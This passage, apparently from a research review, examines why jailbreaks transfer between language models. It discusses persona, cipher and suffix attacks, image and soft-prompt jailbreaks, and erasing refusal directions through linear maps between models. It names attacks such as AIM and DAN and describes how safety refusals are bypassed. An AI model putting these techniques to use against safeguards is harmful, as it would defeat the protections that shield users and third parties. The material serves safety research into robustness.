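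A better control would be distillation from a different teacher. If training Qwen on Gemma's answers improved transfer to Llama as much as training on Llama's answers did, the cause would be fine-tuning in general. Distillation within a family could be another control, because the student copied its teacher's answers but similarity barely changed. If transfer still rose, that would suggest the copied behaviour was the cause, while no rise would support the representation account. The team reports only the similarity for those runs. It also used the best checkpoint from each cross-family run for the suffix test, and if "best" meant best at transfer, the comparison is biased towards distillation.

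### Personas and ciphers

Persona attacks transferred far more often than ciphers, and more often than suffixes. Angell counts as personas both role-play and attacks in which another model rewrites the request, for example as a hypothetical question or an appeal to authority. A cipher changes the text itself, for instance by removing the vowels or encoding the request in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits.

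The conference version's explanation is that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models. On this view, two models will represent a fictional scene in much the same way because both were trained on a great deal of fiction, but they may process a string of encoded characters differently.

A simpler explanation is that the model may not understand enough of the request. Angell gave the example of a request for malicious software with its vowels removed. The model recognised that the user wanted to control another computer, but answered with ordinary instructions for logging in remotely. It didn't refuse, but the cipher had hidden too much of the request for it to answer. When a graded judge scores the responses, such a cipher appears not to transfer even if the second model doesn't refuse.

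Personas were also the most successful attacks overall, and that alone would raise their transfer rate. Suppose personas work on 40% of prompts for every model, ciphers work on 5%, and results on different models are independent. Personas would then transfer 40% of the time and ciphers 5%, even without shared representations. The results would support the explanation in the conference version only if success on one model raised the chance of success on another more for personas than for ciphers, after adjusting for each type's overall success rate.

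Even a high transfer rate for personas wouldn't be evidence of a single weakness, because the group includes both PAIR and DAN, which had opposite effects on the harmfulness and refusal signals in Chua and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Angell also thought jailbreaks probably have several mechanisms, and suggested that personas work by making a model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be harmless.

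The AIM jailbreak transferred unevenly across the 20 models. Angell said it worked extremely well on three to six of them, including Qwen2.5 7B and, as far as he recalled, the Gemma 2 models, but was weak on the rest. A general flaw in how models represent role-play should affect more of them, unless the others have learned to refuse this particular attack. AIM is well known, so developers may well have trained against it.

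### Harmless prompts and the refusal mechanism

Angell and colleagues measured similarity on harmless prompts so that mechanisms that respond only to sensitive requests would have little influence on the score. The general-representations explanation predicts a relation between this score and jailbreak transfer. The refusal explanation doesn't require one, but it can account for one if models with similar representations also tend to learn similar ways of refusing.

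At the seminar, a listener objected that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, but respond to harmful ones in completely different ways. Angell defended the correlation by replying that harmless prompts give a weaker measure of similarity, so finding a correlation despite that is the stronger result. The objection still shows that similarity on harmless prompts can't be sufficient for transfer. Consistent with this, Meade and colleagues found that suffixes transferred far more readily to their own fine-tuned Llama 2 than to Meta's chat version of the same base model.

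Distillation on only harmless answers can still involve refusal. The training included thousands of refusals, and the Qwen student came to resist AIM although none of its training examples contained that attack. Angell compared this to subliminal learning, in which a model trained on number sequences from a model with a preference for owls develops the same preference. If a teacher's harmless answers can pass on how it handles personas, they may also make the student's refusal mechanism more like the teacher's. The increase in transfer would then fit both the refusal explanation and the general one.

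To test whether distillation makes jailbreaks transfer better through shared safety mechanisms or through more general similarity, researchers could fit a linear map between the student and teacher on harmless prompts, then check whether it maps the student's refusal direction onto the teacher's more accurately after distillation. If transfer rose while that match stayed the same, general representations or behaviour would be the better explanation. If general similarity is the cause, inputs that confuse one model on harmless tasks, such as arithmetic or translation, should also transfer better after distillation.

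The reverse experiment would hold general representations nearly constant and vary refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem's models would suit this because they trained each base model to refuse in three different ways. If general representations determine whether jailbreaks transfer, a jailbreak made on one version should usually work on the other two, after accounting for differences in overall robustness. If the refusal mechanism determines it, transfer should be weakest to and from the version trained to reason about safety, whose refusal direction differed most from the other two.

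## The mathematical case that equal behaviour need not mean equal representations

An attack can transfer perfectly between two networks whose activations look nothing alike. Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, prove this for a simple case and test the idea on trained networks. Inferring shared representations from transfer therefore isn't valid in general, although researchers were doing so before jailbreaks existed. Inkawhich and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, made images that fooled one image classifier by shifting its activations at a chosen layer. The images also fooled other classifiers, which they took as a sign that well-trained networks have similar abstract representations. Angell and colleagues make a similar argument about jailbreaks.

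### One function in two sets of coordinates

The proof treats a network as two steps. Network A turns an input $x$ into an activation $\phi(x)$ with $H$ numbers, then takes a weighted sum of them to get a single output, which one can think of as the model's readiness to comply:

$$f_A(x)=\mathbf{w}\cdot\phi(x)$$

Now take any invertible matrix $Q$ and build network B with activation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^{\top}\mathbf{w}$. The matrices cancel, so B gives the same output as A for every input:

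$$f_B(x)=(Q^{\top}\mathbf{w})\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x))=\mathbf{w}\cdot QQ^{-1}\phi(x)=f_A(x)$$

A jailbreak is just another input, so it has exactly the same effect on both networks.

An attacker who can modify network A's activation could instead add a vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to it, which changes the output by $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$. Adding the same vector to network B's activation changes the output by $(Q^{\top}\mathbf{w})\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}=\mathbf{w}\cdot Q\boldsymbol{\delta}$, which is usually a different number.

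For example, let A have weights (2, 0) and let $Q$ be a quarter turn, which gives B the weights (0, −2).

| | Activation in A | Output of A | Activation in B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (3, 5) | 6 | (5, −3) | 6 |
| Attack on the input | (4, 5) | 8 | (5, −4) | 8 |
| (1, 0) added to the activation | (4, 5) | 8 | (6, −3) | 6 |

Both attacks do the same thing to A, but only the attack on the input has any effect on B.

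For a given length, the most effective $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ points along $\mathbf{w}$. The transfer ratio $R$ is the gain this vector produces in B divided by the gain in A:

$$R=\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot Q\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}$$

If $Q$ is a random rotation, $Q\mathbf{w}$ points in a random direction and $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. Its average is zero, because half the time the attack pushes B the wrong way. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is

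$$\mathbb{E}\,|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is about 0.012, so the attack typically keeps about 1% of its strength. By a bound in the proof, the chance that it keeps at least a tenth, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

These figures depend on the rotation being random. If $Q$ doubled every number, B's weights would be twice as large and the same $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ would work twice as well on B as on A. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation, and that a fuller treatment would include their starting weights and the order of their training data.

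### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activations

The team first compared image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They made universal attacks that changed either the pixels or the activations at an inner layer. The pixel attacks worked on the other classifiers about as well as on the source, or slightly less well. The activation attacks failed on the other classifiers, whichever layer the team chose. Classifiers trained from different seeds don't compute exactly the same function, so the pattern in the proof seems to hold even for networks whose behaviour is only similar.

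For language models, the equivalent of an attack on activations is a soft prompt, a set of learned vectors (80 here) that go into the model ahead of the request as if they were tokens. The search can set every number freely, so a soft prompt generally doesn't correspond to any text. A soft prompt only fits models whose activations have the same length, so the team sorted eight models into three groups by length. One group contained Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. Soft prompts made on one model almost never worked on the others in its group. However, the search's success on the source model varied a lot from run to run, which Gupta and colleagues say limits what they can conclude about language models.

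Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. The team fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets for up to 800 steps each, saving a copy every 200 steps, which made 13 versions including the original. Many of the soft prompts made on one version worked just as well on another.

They compared coordinates by running 100 passages of web text through pairs of models and taking the cosine similarity of the two activations for each passage. The average was above 0.9 for any two of the 13 versions and below 0.05 for models trained independently by different developers. CKA, the similarity measure that AnchorRep's training lowers, was above 0.99 between the versions but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 between independent models.

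Cosine similarity compares the fifth number in one activation with the fifth in the other, so it can fall sharply when one network's coordinates are rotated, while CKA stays the same. If $Q$ is a random rotation, the two networks in the proof would have a CKA of exactly 1 and a cosine similarity near 0, and some pairs of independent language models come close to that. But the team's formula for CKA omits the centring step, so a large component common to all of a model's activations can push the score towards 1 even if the models arrange the passages differently. The team also calls its similarity measures heuristic and hasn't shown that they are enough to predict transfer.

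The 13 versions share a parent model and behave much alike, as well as having the same coordinates, so their results don't isolate the effect of shared coordinates. A cleaner experiment would shuffle the order of the numbers in one model's activations and adjust its weights to compensate. The shuffled model would behave exactly as before, and every text jailbreak would still work on it, but a soft prompt made on the original should fail. Gupta and colleagues raise the possibility of using such shuffling as a defence.

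### Why image jailbreaks fail to transfer

The theory was meant to explain a puzzle about vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. In the common adapter design, a vision network turns the image into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts these into vectors the language model can process alongside the text. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 such models. The researchers adjusted an image's pixels until the source model gave harmful answers to a wide range of requests. This worked on every source model, usually within 500 steps, but the images had little or no effect on other models. Even an image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke only those eight.

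Images transferred only between models that were nearly copies of each other. In one test, several models started from identical weights, and one was trained on a dataset that the others extended. An image made on that model raised the others' score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source model. Further training weakened transfer. An image made on a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack. Training the projector alone before the rest of the model prevented transfer, even between models with the same starting weights. An image made on eight near-copies could score close to the maximum on a ninth, unless the ninth had received that separate projector training.

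Many of the failed image transfers were between models built on the same language model, so a failed transfer is very weak evidence that two models refuse in different ways. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that building a vision-language model can accidentally remove the language model's safety training, so there may not have been much refusal to overcome.

Image jailbreaks can also fail to transfer from models that don't use adapters. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) made jailbreak images using the 7-billion-parameter version of Chameleon, a Meta model that converts images into tokens and is trained on images and text together from the start. The images never worked on the 30-billion-parameter Chameleon. On LLaVA-1.6, an adapter model, they raised the success rate from 8.8% to 10.0%, or one extra request out of 80.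 A text suffix made using the same 7-billion-parameter model raised LLaVA's rate to 41.3%. But the suffix fitted to the largest number of requests reached only 7.5%, below the rate with no attack, so the evidence for text transfer here comes mainly from one suffix.

Some of Rando's images weren't a fair test of transfer. Chameleon's image tokeniser blocks gradients, so the team replaced it with one of two continuous approximations while searching for images. When they put the real tokeniser back, images made for individual requests with one approximation fell from a 70.0% success rate to zero on the source model. Images made with the other still had a 47.5% success rate, so their failure on other models is more informative.

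The same study suggests that images and text act on many of the same mechanisms inside a model. Rando and colleagues used only text to train an existing defence, Circuit Breakers, which changes a model's internal representations. New images made directly against the defended Chameleon then worked at most 3.8% of the time, down from about 70%. The defence often made the model produce gibberish, so some of this drop may be due to general damage. If images and text do converge inside the model, the obstacle to image transfer more likely lies in how images enter it.

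Gupta and colleagues attribute the obstacle to transfer to the projector. They ran a suffix search on eight pairs of adapter models and tried each suffix on 14 others, with no image present. Every suffix transferred, although the success rate varied between targets. They then skipped the vision network and optimised the vectors that the projector would normally pass to the language model. These attacks transferred too. When they gave the models ordinary images, no two models had similar activations just after the projector, but models built on the same language model had very similar activations again by the last layer.

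Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested instead that image jailbreaks fail to transfer because an image gives the search too much freedom. There are roughly $10^{100}$ possible 20-token suffixes, but roughly $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible images of the size they used. With so many options, a search can easily overfit to the source models. Soft prompts have the same problem, since 80 vectors of 4,096 numbers amount to 327,680 adjustable values. The failures of images and soft prompts therefore fit both explanations. The classifier experiment favours Gupta's, because pixel changes transferred there even though they also give a search plenty of freedom. The search method probably matters as well. *FORCE* (2025) finds that image attacks rely too heavily on features specific to the source model, and reports substantially better transfer after correcting for this.

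The proof alone doesn't explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer. An image is an input, so if two vision-language models computed the same function, an image jailbreak would transfer perfectly between them, whatever their projectors did. Gupta and colleagues treat an image jailbreak like an attack on activations, because each projector converts the image into its own coordinates. But every language model also converts text into its own coordinates, using a table of token vectors learned in training. The experiments show that separately built models respond much more similarly to strange text than to strange images, and this similarity still needs an explanation.

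### What text transfer can't show

A text jailbreak can transfer between two models whether or not their internal coordinates match, so a successful transfer is not evidence that they match. Even if every known text jailbreak worked on both models, an engineer would therefore still need a way to convert a refusal direction from one model's coordinates to the other's before subtracting it there.

However, the proof assumes that the two networks behave identically, which Vicuna and GPT-4 don't. Equal behaviour guarantees transfer, but it doesn't explain how separately trained models came to behave alike on inputs that neither was likely to have seen in training. The proof shows that transfer doesn't imply matching coordinates. How strongly transfer supports the shared-mechanism hypothesis depends on how often models with different internal mechanisms would happen to share such failures, which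 the proof doesn't establish.

### The reply from linear equivalence

The two networks in the proof are also more alike than they look. B's activation is always $Q^{-1}$ times A's, so a linear map converts one into the other, with $M=Q^{-1}$ and no offset. This is the definition of shared features given earlier. A's refusal direction maps exactly onto B's, and an attacker who knew $M$ could convert the attack on activations as well:

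$$(Q^{\top}\mathbf{w})\cdot(Q^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta})=\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

In the numerical example, the vector (1, 0) becomes (0, −1) after conversion. Adding that to B's activation gives (5, −4) and an output of 8, the same as in A.

Most researchers who say that models share representations mean this kind of correspondence. Hardly anyone expects the individual numbers to match, and the usual measures are designed to ignore rotations. Angell and colleagues' count of common neighbours gives A and B a perfect score if $Q$ is a rotation, because rotation leaves all distances unchanged. So the proof shows that transfer doesn't require matching coordinates, but A and B still share features.

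Gupta and colleagues report that aligning the representation spaces of two models restores the transfer of internal attacks, which fits the reply well. But the 13 Llama versions were aligned because they had a common parent. A stronger test would be to take two independently trained models, fit $M$ on ordinary text, use it to convert a soft prompt, and check whether the converted prompt works. Success would be far better evidence of shared features than the transfer of a text jailbreak, since the attack would depend on the map being right. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the soft prompt might be too fragile to survive small errors in the map.

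### Identical outputs and nearly identical outputs

Under mild conditions, two language models with identical outputs must have linearly related representations at the last layer. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) builds on this known result. The linear relation between A and B therefore need not be just a product of how Gupta and colleagues built B.

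Write $\mathbf{a}(x)$ for the last-layer activation at the point where the model predicts the next token. Each token $y$ in the vocabulary has a learned vector $\mathbf{u}_y$, and the model makes the probability of $y$ proportional to $\exp(\mathbf{a}(x)\cdot\mathbf{u}_y)$. If $y_0$ is any fixed token, then

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=\mathbf{a}(x)\cdot(\mathbf{u}_y-\mathbf{u}_{y_0})$$

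Suppose models A and B have activations of the same length and give every token the same probability after every input. The left side is then equal for both. Choose as many tokens as there are numbers in an activation, and put the differences $\mathbf{u}_y-\mathbf{u}_{y_0}$ into the columns of a matrix $U_A$ for model A and $U_B$ for model B. This gives

$$U_B^{\top}\mathbf{a}_B(x)=U_A^{\top}\mathbf{a}_A(x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbf{a}_B(x)=(U_B^{\top})^{-1}U_A^{\top}\,\mathbf{a}_A(x)$$

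so one matrix converts A's activations into B's for every input. The argument needs enough independent token vectors for the matrices to be invertible. That is easy to satisfy, because a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens while an activation has only thousands of numbers.

Real models never match exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that a close match in output probabilities doesn't guarantee similar representations. They construct two models in which every activation lies nearest to the vector of the token the model predicts, but the vectors are arranged differently. "Cat" might sit beside "dog" in one model and beside "ship" in the other. As the vectors get longer, both models put almost all the probability on the same top choice, and the arrangement of the other vectors hardly affects the output. When they increased the length from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence,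 which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The correlation between the two models' activations, after the best linear conversion, stayed at about 0.001 or below.

They saw something similar when they trained a small image classifier twice, with only two numbers per activation. In one run trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other between cars and horses, although both runs had nearly the same error on test images. The two runs' probabilities still differed considerably, so the experiment shows that training can rearrange the categories, but not that it does so while leaving the outputs almost identical. The restriction to two numbers also makes such rearrangements more likely than in a large model. In further experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar outputs and more similar representations.

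The theorem may well matter for refusal, because a model that is about to refuse puts most of its probability on a few standard openings. Two models can therefore agree almost perfectly on their refusals while their activations still differ. The results apply only to the last layer, whereas researchers usually measure the refusal direction in much earlier layers. According to Nielsen and colleagues, what a model's outputs imply about its intermediate layers is still an open problem.

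### Equal behaviour from different algorithms

A full counterexample to the inference from transfer to shared features would be two networks that behave the same but use different algorithms, with no linear map between their activations. If only one output matters, such as readiness to comply, two networks with equal outputs and no linear map between their activations are easy to construct. Let $h$ and $k$ be two properties of a request. Network A has the activation $(h, k)$ and outputs $h$. Network B has the activation $(h+k^3,\ k^3)$ and subtracts the second number from the first, so it also outputs $h$. Every jailbreak that works on A therefore works equally well on B, even though no matrix turns $k$ into $k^3$ for every request.

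Gupta's argument about inputs therefore holds even when the reply doesn't apply, because it requires only that the two outputs be equal. But a mathematical example doesn't show that training ever produces such pairs. Researchers would need to find two language models that refuse the same requests and are vulnerable to the same attacks. They would then have to show that the best linear map fitted on ordinary prompts doesn't map one model's refusal direction onto the other's, or that different components produce the refusals.

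Nguyen, Dras and Naseem trained two versions of Llama 3.1 to refuse, one by plain imitation and one by reasoning. These versions come fairly close to an example of equal behaviour with different representations, but their behaviour was only partly similar. Even equal failure rates wouldn't show that they failed on the same prompts.

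## Comparisons of models with known training histories

Shared training data might explain why models from rival companies sometimes respond similarly to gibberish. Testing this requires knowing what data each model was trained on, which companies rarely disclose, so the best evidence comes from models that researchers trained themselves.

### Vicuna and ChatGPT

Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations between people and ChatGPT. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* offers this as a reason suffixes made on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5. Vicuna is in some sense a distilled copy of that model, and earlier research on image classifiers found that attacks transfer better between distilled models than between independent ones.

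The 2023 results only partly fit this explanation. The better Vicuna suffix raised compliance by 32.5 percentage points on GPT-3.5 and by 2.6 on Claude 1, as predicted. But it also raised compliance by 31.7 points on Google's PaLM 2, which had no such link to Vicuna. The PaLM 2 test allowed several tries per request, so the true gain was probably smaller. Zou and colleagues also suggest that some transfer may be normal among models "trained on any similar sources". This claim is much broader, because nearly all language models learn from similar web text.

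One proposed test is to make distilled copies of Claude, GPT-4 and other models, and see whether developing attacks on these copies makes them work better on the originals. A convincing version would try the suffixes from every copy on every original, to check whether using a copy of Claude improves attacks on Claude more than attacks on GPT-4.

Later studies ran parts of this test on open models. Angell and colleagues found that suffixes transferred better from a student model to its teacher after the student had trained on the teacher's harmless answers, but they had no control with a different teacher. An earlier experiment by Meade and colleagues was closer to Zou's proposal in one respect, because the student also learned its teacher's refusals.

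### Copying refusals without copying robustness

Meade and colleagues studied three imitation models: Vicuna, a similar model called Koala, and one of their own. They made the third by training the base version of Llama 2 7B on Llama 2 Chat's answers to prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. It therefore had the same pretraining, size and architecture as the Llama 2 Chat model it imitated. They also used Llama 2 Chat's system prompt and chat template.

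The student copied the refusals almost perfectly. On five sets of harmful requests without suffixes, it gave one harmful answer, while Llama 2 Chat gave none. Vicuna and Koala gave harmful answers at average rates of 12% and 20%.

The student did not copy its teacher's robustness. A suffix search on the student reached a high success rate within the first few steps, while the same search on Llama 2 Chat was slow and often failed. The student was trained on its teacher's answers to ordinary prompts, but many different refusal rules would produce the same behavior on those prompts and different behavior on the unusual strings that a suffix search finds.

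In the same study, the teacher, Llama 2 Chat, did not appear to share the student's weaknesses. Suffixes from the student had almost no effect on it, although the two had the same base model. This is only limited evidence against Zou's explanation, because Llama 2 Chat was a far harder target than GPT-3.5. It resisted suffixes from every source model, so the experiment could hardly have detected a modest benefit from distillation.

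Imitation can pass on some robustness if the student model learns more than the teacher's refusals. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model resisted attacks better when trained on safety analyses from either of two much larger models than when trained on its own. However, *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that some of the most robust image classifiers produce students with poor robustness, even under training methods designed to transfer robustness.

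### Models from one developer

Models from one developer often don't share most of their jailbreaks, which suggests that shared training data isn't enough for transfer. Suffixes failed to transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2, and attacks evolved on one generation of Gemma rarely produced harmful answers on another. In other tests, attacks did transfer within a family. Hofer and colleagues' prompt injections, for example, worked on much larger Qwen models but hardly at all on models from other families.

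Researchers disagree partly because they count different things as a shared weakness. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) finds that models in the same family, including the two sizes of Llama 2, tend to be weak against the same broad types of attack and harm. Two models can share these broad weaknesses and still fail on different prompts.

Model families are also a poor test of the data explanation, because developers don't publish how much training data two generations share, and they change the safety training, design and size at the same time.

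### How data can arrange a network's features

Shared training data could also produce transfer by giving models similar internal mechanisms. One way this could happen is through superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Llama 3 8B, for example, chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using an activation of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, so some of the token directions overlap.

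Suppose the features have directions $\mathbf{v}_1, \mathbf{v}_2, \ldots$ of length 1, and feature $i$ is present with strength $a_i$. The activation is the sum of all the $a_i\mathbf{v}_i$. When the network reads feature $j$ by taking a dot product with $\mathbf{v}_j$, it gets

$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. An attacker can exploit it by making small changes to features that should not affect the decision.

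In an invented example, two networks each store evidence for four classes, A to D, in two numbers. Network 1 gives opposite directions to A and C, and to B and D, so its value for A is the evidence for A minus the evidence for C. Network 2 gives opposite directions to A and D, and to B and C.

| | Evidence for A, B, C, D | Network 1 reads A, B as | Network 2 reads A, B as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1.0, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.6 |
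| After the attack | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.7, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.6 |

The attack changes each number by 0.1. A still has the most evidence, but Network 1 now chooses B. In Network 2 the same changes cancel out, so the attack fails to transfer. The two networks gave identical readings for A and B on the original input. The attack fails on Network 2 only because the networks arrange the features differently.

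In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress evidence for several classes into fewer numbers than there were classes, then choose the class with the most evidence. When a network had as many numbers as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. To study transfer, the team varied which classes tended to appear together in the training data. For each type of data, they compared 45 pairs of networks, and the two networks in each pair differed only in their random seed.

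| Classes in the training data | Arrangement of features in the two networks | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared independently | Varied freely | 5% |
| Appeared in pairs | Partly the same | 33% |
| Formed a cycle, with neighbours often appearing together | Nearly the same, apart from rotation | 98% |

A network makes fewer errors if features that often appear together interfere little with each other. Strong correlations in the data therefore leave few good ways to arrange the features, and networks trained from different seeds end up with similar arrangements. Rotating the whole arrangement does not affect an attack on the input, because interference depends only on the angles between features. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' proof that such attacks can transfer between networks with different coordinates.

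The first row is the most relevant to the data explanation because the networks in each pair had learned from the same kind of data, yet only 5% of attacks transferred. Similar data led to transfer only when correlations in the data forced the networks into similar arrangements.

These transfer rates come from toy networks, and the team shows that superposition can cause this kind of vulnerability, not that it usually does. In larger image classifiers, the directions for different classes also overlapped in similar ways across random seeds, presumably because cats look more like dogs than like trucks. It is not known whether something similar happens with refusal in language models. If training on web text made the directions for "harmful" and "fictional" overlap in the same way in two models, putting a request in a story might weaken the harmfulness signal in both.

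### When data is a cause and when it is a rival

In the toy networks, the data affects transfer by shaping the mechanism, so the two belong to one explanation. An invented example shows why data would predict transfer even if the mechanism did all the work. Suppose refusal mechanisms correspond in 80% of model pairs with common data and in 20% of other pairs, and that jailbreaks transfer 60% of the time when the mechanisms correspond and 10% when they don't. The overall transfer rates are

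$$0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.1=50\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.1=20\%$$

Common data raises transfer from 20% to 50%. But among pairs with corresponding mechanisms, the rate is 60% with or without common data.

Shared training data is a rival explanation when it causes jailbreaks to transfer without giving the models a shared safety mechanism. For example, if two developers use public collections of refusals that contain only English, both models may answer harmful requests in Zulu. The same prompts would then work on both because neither model had learned to refuse in Zulu, so the prompts wouldn't be disabling anything. The mechanisms the models use to refuse in English could be completely different.

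Separating the two cases requires changing either the pretraining or the safety data while keeping the other the same, then comparing the jailbreaks that work and the models' safety mechanisms.

### The same safety training after different pretraining

Chang and colleagues studied 150 small models. They started from public models with a billion parameters, pretrained on 25 different datasets with three random seeds per dataset. They gave each of these models the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order each time. They then tried about 3,200 existing jailbreak prompts on all the resulting models, sampling 20 responses to each prompt.

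| What two models share besides the safety data | Correlation between their non-refusal rates | Prompts that work at least 90% of the time on one model and also do on the other | How often the better of two attack templates becomes the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

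The last column covers templates whose success rates differed by 10 to 20 percentage points on the first model.

Sharing a pretraining run adds 0.173 to the correlation, while sharing only the data adds 0.032. The team also repeated one run twice with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, leaving only small differences in hardware, software and rounding. Models from these repeated runs had a correlation of 0.844, not much above the 0.814 for separate seeds on that dataset, so even identical data in identical order doesn't determine which jailbreaks will work.

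The study probably understates how much data matters. Many of the 25 datasets are different selections or mixtures from the same few web collections, so models in the last row still share a lot of data. They also have the same safety data, which may account for part of the 0.779. Data had a larger effect on how often the models failed. The choice of dataset accounted for about 49% of the variation in overall non-refusal rates and the pretraining run for 32%, although both estimates are very uncertain. That could help explain why models in a family have similar broad profiles but don't share particular attacks.

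The automated judge counted many refusals as compliance. But when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, models from the same run still agreed more closely than models from separate runs. The correlations were 0.64 within a run and 0.48 between runs, before correcting for the small number of samples.

### Corresponding refusal directions, different weaknesses

Chang and colleagues also compared the mechanisms, using 12 models trained on one of the datasets. Models from the same run had almost identical refusal directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. The average between models from separate runs was −0.02, as one would expect if each run had its own coordinates.

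They then fitted a rotation from one model's activations to another's, using 512 prompts that they had not used to find the refusal directions. With this rotation, they mapped a refusal direction into a model from a different training run and erased it there. Compliance with plain harmful requests rose, on average, 90% as much as it did when they erased that model's own refusal direction. The figure was 0.3% without the rotation and 4% with a rotation fitted on mismatched prompts. This experiment is close to the test of shared features that the linear map $M$ allows, and the models mostly pass it.

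The match may be looser than these figures suggest. About half the activations used to fit the rotation came from template tokens that appear in every prompt. Fitting it without those tokens reduced the carried-over direction's alignment with the model's own direction from above 0.9 to between 0.12 and 0.30 in one group of models. Some poorly aligned directions also removed refusal as effectively as the model's own. The team concludes that the direction can be carried over, but does not conclude that the second model uses the same one.

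These models appear to have corresponding refusal directions, yet they fail on noticeably different jailbreaks. One possible reason is that a given prompt activates the direction strongly in one model and weakly in the other. To test this, the team edited one model's activations as it processed each jailbreak prompt, moving them along the model's own refusal direction to the level, relative to its usual range, that the prompt produced in a model from another run. The correlation between the two models' non-refusal rates rose from 0.80–0.84 to 0.89–0.90, which closed about 48% of the gap to the correlation between two models from the same run. When the team assigned the levels to the wrong prompts, the two models agreed less than before the edit.

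This result is among the most direct evidence for the refusal explanation, because the edit changes which jailbreaks work, not just how many. It also shows that having corresponding refusal mechanisms isn't enough for jailbreaks to transfer between two models. The same prompts must also leave the mechanism inactive in both. In these small models, whether they did depended heavily on the pretraining run.

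However, the edit was at layer 13 of 16, where activity may partly reflect a decision the model has already made. Chang and colleagues checked this by using the same layer to estimate how likely the model was to begin with a refusal. Differences in that estimate had a correlation of 0.35 with differences in vulnerability, compared with 0.58 for differences along the refusal direction. The direction therefore seems to contain information about more than the choice of the first word.

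### The same pretraining with different safety data

The reverse comparison would show how much the safety data contributes. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) comes close but again varies the pretraining, comparing six branches of one run that differ only in the last part of their pretraining data. All six refused plain harmful requests about equally often after the same supervised fine-tuning, but they diverged after the same preference optimization. The branch whose final pretraining data included safety material then refused significantly more often than four of the others. Models that seem equally safe after one training stage can therefore respond differently to the next, but refusal rates don't show whether they share jailbreaks.

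Chang and colleagues took a step towards the reverse comparison by retraining three of their base models with a different collection of public safety data. The advantage of sharing a pretraining run barely changed, from 0.175 to 0.178, but both figures compare models with the same safety data. The more informative comparison is between two versions of one base model trained on different safety data. A correlation near 0.98 would mean that pretraining largely determines which jailbreaks work, while one near 0.8 would mean that changing the safety data matters about as much as repeating the pretraining.

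If the correlation did fall, the refusal directions would help to show why. An edit could give each prompt the same refusal activity in both versions. If the versions still failed on different prompts, the safety data would be affecting transfer through something other than the refusal mechanism, as a rival explanation requires. If the edit removed most of the difference, the data would be acting through that mechanism.

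## Comparisons of prompts by their wording and form

Several models may fail on the same jailbreak simply because of how it is written. To test this, researchers rewrite the same harmful request in a different tense, style or format and see how many models stop refusing.

In the strong form of this explanation, certain wordings or formats switch off refusal by themselves, so a prompt written that way should work on nearly any model. The weak form only requires that safety training at different companies covers similar kinds of request, mostly short and direct ones, and leaves similar gaps. If a company fills one of those gaps, attacks that rely on it stop transferring to that company's models. Neither form requires the models to refuse through similar mechanisms.

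### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations for why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives: developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can set these goals against each other. For example, if a model follows an instruction to open its answer with enthusiasm, it is then unlikely to refuse. Every chat model learns to follow instructions, so this explanation predicts that jailbreaks will transfer broadly, though less to models whose developers give safety more weight.

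The second account, mismatched generalization, starts from the fact that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can therefore understand requests in forms that it never learned to refuse. Write $C_m$ for the forms that model $m$ can understand and $S_m$ for those its safety training reaches. An attack in form $f$ should work on $m$ if

$$f\in C_m \quad\text{and}\quad f\notin S_m$$

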